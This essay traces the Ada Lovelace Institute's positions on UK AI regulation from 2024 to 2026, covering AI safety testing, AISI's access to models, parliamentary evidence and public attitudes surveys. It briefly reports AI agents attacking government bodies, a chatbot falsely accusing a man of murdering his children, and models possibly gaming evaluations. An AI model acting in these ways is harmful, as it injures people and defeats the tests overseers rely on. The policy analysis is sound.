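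The researchers looked closely at two methods, benchmarking and red teaming. Benchmarking gives a model a standard set of questions and compares its score with other models' scores. It is repeatable, but a slight change in a question's wording can change the answer, and a high score may have little to do with harm in real use. In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. This can uncover problems that a fixed list would miss, but it is slow and expensive, and it can harm the testers' wellbeing. Two red teams may also work so differently that nobody can compare their results.

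The interviewees said that a worrying test result did not always change what a company did. Tests also tended to serve companies' needs or academic curiosity more than regulators' needs. In IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, Strait called evaluation a new field with useful insights but without "robust standards and practices".

The institute still wanted governments to invest in testing. It recommended research into how models work internally, certification of outside testers and more public involvement in designing tests. It also suggested that officials keep some tests secret to prevent gaming. AISI already keeps some details of its methods confidential, according to All Tech Is Human. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model on the test, but it doesn't ensure that the public will use the same model that was tested.

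The researchers judged evaluations most practical at the time for exploring risks, less practical for investigating a particular model or company, and least practical for licensing models before release. This is awkward for the institute, which had called for approval before release in both *Safe before sale* and *Safety first?*. If the tests are too weak to support a licence, requiring approval may give the public false confidence and give companies an official endorsement to advertise.

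The positions are compatible, because a regulator could refuse approval when a company withholds information, even if the tests are crude. Mandatory tests might also improve faster than voluntary ones. But in 2024 the institute's own evidence supported a legal right to inspect models more strongly than it supported licensing them, because inspection would help with the two uses that the researchers thought most practical.

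The institute continued to study what AI regulators could learn from the governance of other high-tech sectors, and published a report on the subject, *New rules?*, on 31 October 2024.

### From Seoul to Delhi

Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the institute told the leaders attending that companies were releasing products faster than anyone could test them, and that voluntary agreements were already starting to break down. At the summit, sixteen companies made another voluntary agreement, promising to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models.

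The UK's position changed in February 2025, when it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. A few days later, AISI changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", which came close to reversing what the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for before Bletchley. Rachovitsa explains that security means protecting AI systems from attackers and other outside threats, whereas safety also covers accidental harm to individuals and society.

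Rachovitsa goes further and argues that AISI now focuses only on security, which seems overstated. In late 2026 AISI still listed research on human influence, societal resilience and whether AI systems behave as intended. However, bias and discrimination, which were among its testing priorities in 2023, are missing from its current examples of research areas. Both are among the everyday harms that the Ada Lovelace Institute had most wanted it to examine.

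The 2026 summit was held in Delhi. The Ada Lovelace Institute's position on the Paris and Delhi summits is harder to trace than its position on the first two.

### AISI's powers and access in late 2026

AISI, where Strait reportedly went in 2025, has grown to more than 100 technical staff. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call AISI "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. Its legal position has barely changed since the criticisms of 2024.

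| Criticism or proposal in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access | Still true |
| Testers mostly use an API and cannot see training data | AISI reports "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but has no legal right to it |
| AISI cannot block a release | Still true |
| AISI should test products in use, alongside sector regulators | Its listed research is mostly about the models themselves |
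| Effective regulation would cost over £100 million a year | AISI receives £66 million a year and is not a regulator |

In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the same weakness in *Guardrails for growth*. It warned that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

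A dispute in September had shown how easily AISI could lose access to new models. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). If the companies complied, AISI lost its chance to test three major models before their release.

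The Trump administration then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle were therefore right that voluntary access was fragile, although in 2024 they worried about reluctant companies, and this time the pressure came from a foreign government. Voluntary access still has advantages, because companies may be more open with researchers who help them fix problems than with an authority that could ban their products. AISI's record suggests that this openness has been useful.

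The law they proposed would have helped only partly. The UK would have required OpenAI and Anthropic to provide access while the US government asked them to refuse it, and the companies would probably have delayed the British release until the US had finished. AISI could then have tested the models before British customers used them, but those customers would have had to wait. Such a law would do less about models that anyone can download. The Commons committee points out that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of UK law, develop most of the leading models, and that open models are difficult to control after release.

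## AI law, public services and public opinion, mid-2024 to December 2026

Before the 2024 general election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won, but by October 2025 ministers had not begun to consult on a bill. That month Michael Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, what he thought the law was missing. The transcript is *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

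Birtwistle said that the UK does regulate AI, "but only incidentally and not well". Laws written for other purposes, such as data protection and equality law, can apply when an organisation uses AI. But very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying it, except in fields like medicine where a company must show that a product is safe. He named several of the same gaps as the institute's July 2023 report, including recruitment and benefits, and pointed out that the remit of education regulators does not explicitly cover technology in schools. Regulators were still short of money. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had said that its funding limited its response to AI.

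Policy had changed direction since 2023, becoming what Birtwistle called "uncritical and deregulatory". Ministers had asked regulators to explain how they would support economic growth and had promised to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%. A new Data (Use and Access) Act made it easier for organisations to automate decisions about people. He also mentioned that a former Amazon executive had become chair of the competition regulator, which then dropped its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. He left the committee to infer that the two events were connected, which their order alone doesn't establish.

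### Options short of a heavy rulebook

Birtwistle complained that people discuss AI law as if the only choices were no control and a huge set of rules that stifles innovation. He suggested three lighter options.

The first was what he called "no regrets" requirements, duties that any future system would need anyway, such as transparency, particularly from the largest companies. The second was a framework law like the recent Automated Vehicles Act, which sets up institutions and powers first and leaves detailed standards for later. The third was for ministers to give regulators a reserve power to remove a product from the UK market. Companies would not need permission to launch a product, but they would know that a regulator could act if it proved dangerous.

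These are sensible starting points, but each is incomplete. A framework law leaves the difficult choices to whoever writes the standards, often with less parliamentary scrutiny. A power to remove models comes too late for any that people have already downloaded.

It is also doubtful that they would have satisfied Birtwistle. When the chair asked for final recommendations, he gave two: more money and stronger powers for existing regulators, and a system that makes those who build AI manage its risks. He said the second would include "pre-market requirements", which are much stricter than a reserve power. Six weeks later Imogen Parker publicly argued for the same thing, writing in *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) that AI should be "safe before sale", the title of the institute's 2023 report on foundation models.

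### The case for waiting

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked Birtwistle whether it was better to regulate despite uncertainty or to wait and risk acting too late. Birtwistle did not accept that the uncertainty was so great. The government had set up its first AI policy bodies seven years earlier, scientists had since produced two international reports on AI safety, and researchers had documented harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. He agreed that people understood extreme risks less well, but thought it sensible to prepare for the plausible ones.

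This answers about half of the objection. A minister can know that recruitment software discriminates without knowing which rule would reduce the discrimination at a reasonable cost, and the institute's own research in 2024 found that tests of AI models were often unreliable. But this uncertainty is a poor reason to reject a transparency duty, which would produce some of the missing evidence.

Another witness, Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton, passed on a remark by Professor Missy Cummings that it is sometimes good to be second. On that view, Britain could let the EU make the mistakes and then copy what works. This was quite a good argument in October 2025, but it became weaker when the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December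 2027 and August 2028. Britain would probably have to wait until the end of the decade to see how those duties work in practice.

The institute was uneasy about the EU's plans before legislators agreed them. Birtwistle told the committee that small businesses wanted a well-resourced regulator that could quickly tell them whether a product was acceptable, not simply fewer rules from Brussels. In December 2025, Parker criticised the UK and the EU for choosing lighter regulation than they had once planned, even though the public wanted stricter controls. The institute's view of the final text is unclear. The text also added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of real people, so it was not purely deregulatory.

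Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the government's approach in February 2026. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he argued that existing law already applies to AI, that regulating particular harms is better than regulating a technology, and that AISI helps developers reduce risks before release. His best example was chatbots. Ministers had noticed that some fell outside the Online Safety Act, so they sought a power in another bill to bring them in, which is much quicker than writing a general AI law.

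The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to notice the gaps in regulation. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked Narayan whether the government had completed an analysis of those gaps for AI. He replied that he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had done their own. The approach is most likely to miss harms in areas with no dedicated regulator, such as recruitment and benefits. Baroness Chakrabarti said three regulators had told the committee that none of them could forbid a new AI product. Narayan did not dispute this, and said that most regulators check compliance after release.

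### Liability, AI assistants and biometrics

Birtwistle argued that AI causes trouble for existing law because governments often control risks by regulating the people involved. They license drivers, doctors and teachers, who can lose their careers if they behave badly. A chatbot that acts as an adviser or companion has no career to lose, so governments have to find a company to hold responsible.

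Liability rules determine which company pays. If the customer always pays for a flaw that only the developer can fix, the developer has less reason to fix it. Birtwistle thought the UK would "probably need to tweak the liability rules" to encourage companies to manage risks after a product goes on sale. He promised a report on the subject in November 2025.

Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster who appeared beside him, described the case of a Norwegian man who asked a chatbot what it knew about him. It correctly named his home town, but falsely said he had murdered two of his children. When he complained, the company could offer him little, and he had to take legal action with no certainty of success. Under better liability rules, he would at least know whom to sue and what he needed to prove.

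Birtwistle also promised two reports on AI assistants, one on their effects, including their use as companions, and one on people's legal protections, which he said were "very few". He was concerned about manipulation, psychological dependence and the influence that a persuasive system can gain over its user. The institute had already published a briefing on assistants, *Delegation Nation*, by early 2025. In a survey that it ran with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, 7% of respondents had used a mental health chatbot. The researchers put this at about two million people, but 7% of UK adults would be closer to four million.

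In May 2025, the institute proposed a dedicated law on biometrics. Biometric systems identify people from their faces, voices or other physical traits, and some newer ones try to infer emotions, attention or truthfulness. Birtwistle said that rail and transport bodies in Britain had included these inferential systems in pilots. He considered them a problem because they misjudge people when they fail and expose something private when they succeed.

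Birtwistle used police facial recognition to argue that a law can help people who want to use a technology. In the Bridges case of 2020, a court found one police use of facial recognition unlawful and set out what would make such use lawful. Five years later, according to Birtwistle, many police forces still found the law so unclear that they hesitated to use the technology. The Metropolitan Police was enthusiastic, but others privately felt that they were making decisions about human rights that national government should make. Ministers were about to consult on regulation, partly for this reason.

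In the 2024 survey, 91% of respondents thought police facial recognition was beneficial, but 39% were also concerned about it. Concern was higher among Black respondents (57%) and Asian respondents (52%). A law with clear limits fits these answers better than a ban.

### What the public attitudes survey can show

The same survey found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, which is the institute's favourite statistic. The survey's method was good, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) describes it in detail. The researchers invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel, and 3,513 took part between 25 October and 24 November 2024, most of them online and 222 by telephone. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the results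 to match the UK population.

Survey respondents could choose several answers when asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI. Laws and regulations were the most common choice, at 72%, while 65% chose procedures for appealing against a decision by AI and 61% chose information on how a system reached its decision.

Birtwistle told the committee that 72% of people had said regulation was "the number one thing" that would increase their comfort. This isn't quite right, because although regulation was the most popular answer, someone who chose it might have cared more about appeals. Fong then attributed the 72% to an Oxford study of over 3,700 people and described it as the share who wanted more regulation. He seems to have combined two surveys, because the Oxford Internet Institute had publicised a separate poll of 3,727 adults for the Tony Blair Institute.

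The figure had been 62% in the previous survey (2022/23). The ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 72% is only about 1.5 points either way, or slightly more after weighting. But the researchers warned that comparisons between the two surveys are indicative rather than conclusive. Each survey questioned different people, the first left out Northern Ireland, and respondents in the second had just answered questions about a different mix of technologies. Demand for regulation probably rose, but by an uncertain amount.

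It is less clear what people were demanding, because "laws and regulations" could mean a new AI act, better enforcement of data protection law or a ban on something in particular. The question also didn't mention any drawbacks, such as higher prices or a later release. A more useful result for Birtwistle's proposals is that 88% thought it important that government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is very close to his reserve power. But this question didn't mention drawbacks either, and few people would say that stopping serious harm is unimportant.

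Birtwistle evidently saw the difficulty. He told the committee that the institute would soon publish polling on trade-offs, in which people put fairness, safety and positive social effects ahead of economic benefits, the speed of innovation and international competition. Answers to such questions are much better evidence for a law, although they still show what people say in a survey rather than what they would give up.

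Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Tvesha Sippy of the Alan Turing Institute wrote the 2025 report. Octavia Field Reid contributed "substantive input", as did Helen Margetts, one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's first board members. Field Reid also commented on the survey in the press, saying that developers and government needed to take account of "public expectations, concerns and experiences", according to Greenberg in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI*.

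Three of the institute's researchers worked with Sippy, Margetts and others on a further analysis, published in 2025, of how political views affect attitudes to AI. NatCen, the research organisation that published it, reported that people's politics influenced how they saw the benefits and risks, but that support for regulation was common across the political spectrum. This helps the institute, which has to persuade whichever party is in power.

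### AI in public services

While Birtwistle worked on the law, Parker concentrated on how the state buys and uses AI. In March 2025 the institute published a briefing that combined more than 30 of its publications from six years of work on the public sector. The briefing warned that lack of trust could stop people adopting AI tools, and that public bodies needed to evaluate the tools properly, according to Allott (2025), in *Some frontline professionals reluctant to use AI tools, research finds*. A blog post that May added four recommendations for strengthening what its title called "the foundations for AI in the public sector".

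Public bodies can set conditions on the software they buy without waiting for Parliament. A council can ask a supplier for evidence that its software works equally well for different groups, and buy from someone else if the supplier refuses. Birtwistle called procurement rules "another great mechanism" for making companies manage risk. Narayan told the human rights committee that the government already uses standard contracts with mandatory clauses on privacy, security and fairness, but he could not say what powers the Government Digital Service, which sets common standards, has to enforce them. Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, reminded him of an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to look for benefit fraud. It had produced discriminatory results, which campaign groups exposed.

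Parker is also concerned about whether public bodies know what they gain from their spending on AI. In May 2026 the institute published *Measuring up*, a briefing on claims that AI makes the public sector more productive. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, described it as a report on whether AI oversight works, but Parker's own article and several other accounts say it is about productivity. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, noted that UK productivity had been stubbornly low for at least two decades, so ministers' hope that AI will help is understandable.

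The evidence for that hope is often weak. *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (Eichler, 2026) reports that a single estimate can influence decisions worth billions of pounds and the planning of thousands of jobs, yet most studies look narrowly at time or cost savings. According to Digital Watch's summary of the briefing, *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*, the studies often leave out service quality, staff wellbeing, fairness and the cost of introducing the technology.

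AI transcription in social work, another of Parker's subjects, is a good example. Suppose a council has 100 social workers who each make ten visits a week, and software that writes up the notes saves half an hour per visit. The supplier can advertise a saving of 500 hours a week. If checking the notes takes 15 minutes per visit, the saving falls to 250 hours. The council saves no money unless it employs fewer people, and families benefit only if social workers spend the extra time on them. A missed error could also stay on a child's file for years. The software may still be worth buying, but the advertised saving is a poor basis for that decision.

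Parker has supported a What Works centre for AI in public services. Britain already has such centres in fields like education and policing. They collect studies and tell practitioners which methods have good evidence. A centre for AI would save every council from running its own trial, but it would have trouble keeping up because a supplier may change its model several times before researchers finish studying the first version.

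### New pressure for a law in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked the government in the House of Lords how it assessed the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). Andy Burnham became prime minister the following month and gave Narayan a seat in Cabinet. News then broke that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

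In October Birtwistle told Breese that the attacks were the result of "humans developing and deploying software, regardless of intent". He said only the developers and deployers, in this case OpenAI, could be responsible, because nobody else could have changed the outcome. This argument is persuasive, and it means that an agent's unexpected behaviour does not excuse the company. But this is the easiest case, since OpenAI had both built and run the agents. If a bank had built an agent on OpenAI's model, both companies could have changed the outcome, and the law would have to divide the responsibility between them.

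Narayan still doubted that he needed a bill, and at the Labour conference in September he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could escape human control, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain, and most of the AI that British people use comes from abroad.

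Two parliamentary committees disagreed with him. The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had heard Birtwistle. In September, its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee objected that large developers can too freely pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on inferring people's emotions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

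In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. They include AISI's lack of legal powers, the absence of mandatory incident reporting, which the institute had raised in 2023, and weak protection for whistleblowers, which it had raised in 2021. The committee thought no single law would be enough and suggested combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

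| Birtwistle, October 2025 | Human rights committee, September 2026 | Business committee, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for developers before sale | Due diligence duties for developers | Safety evidence before release |
| Power to remove products | Ban on the most dangerous uses, with strong sanctions | Power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Liability rules that encourage good risk management | Responsibility for those best able to prevent harm | Better liability and redress |
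| More money and powers for existing regulators | A new AI regulator | Legal powers of access to models |

These striking similarities don't prove that the institute persuaded anyone. The human rights committee held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions, many of them presumably from people with similar views. Neither committee names the institute in the summary of its report. The committees also differ from Birtwistle in places. He had spoken favourably of the EU's law, whereas Alex Sobel, who questioned him in 2025 and later chaired the human rights committee, said that no country's approach was fit for purpose (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

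The government missed its 14 November deadline to answer the human rights committee. Ten campaigners and experts complained to Burnham in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December. The signatories came from groups including Big Brother Watch, the Public Law Project and Privacy International, where Carly Kind once worked. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not sign and has given no public reason, but the letter demands a bill without any exemption that would weaken the protection of rights, a firmer line than Birtwistle took in his evidence.

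Burnham told the Labour conference that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop a global code for AI. He has since indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). This order makes some sense because a British law has limited reach over foreign developers, but even a very good global code would not give a rejected job applicant in Britain a regulator to complain to.
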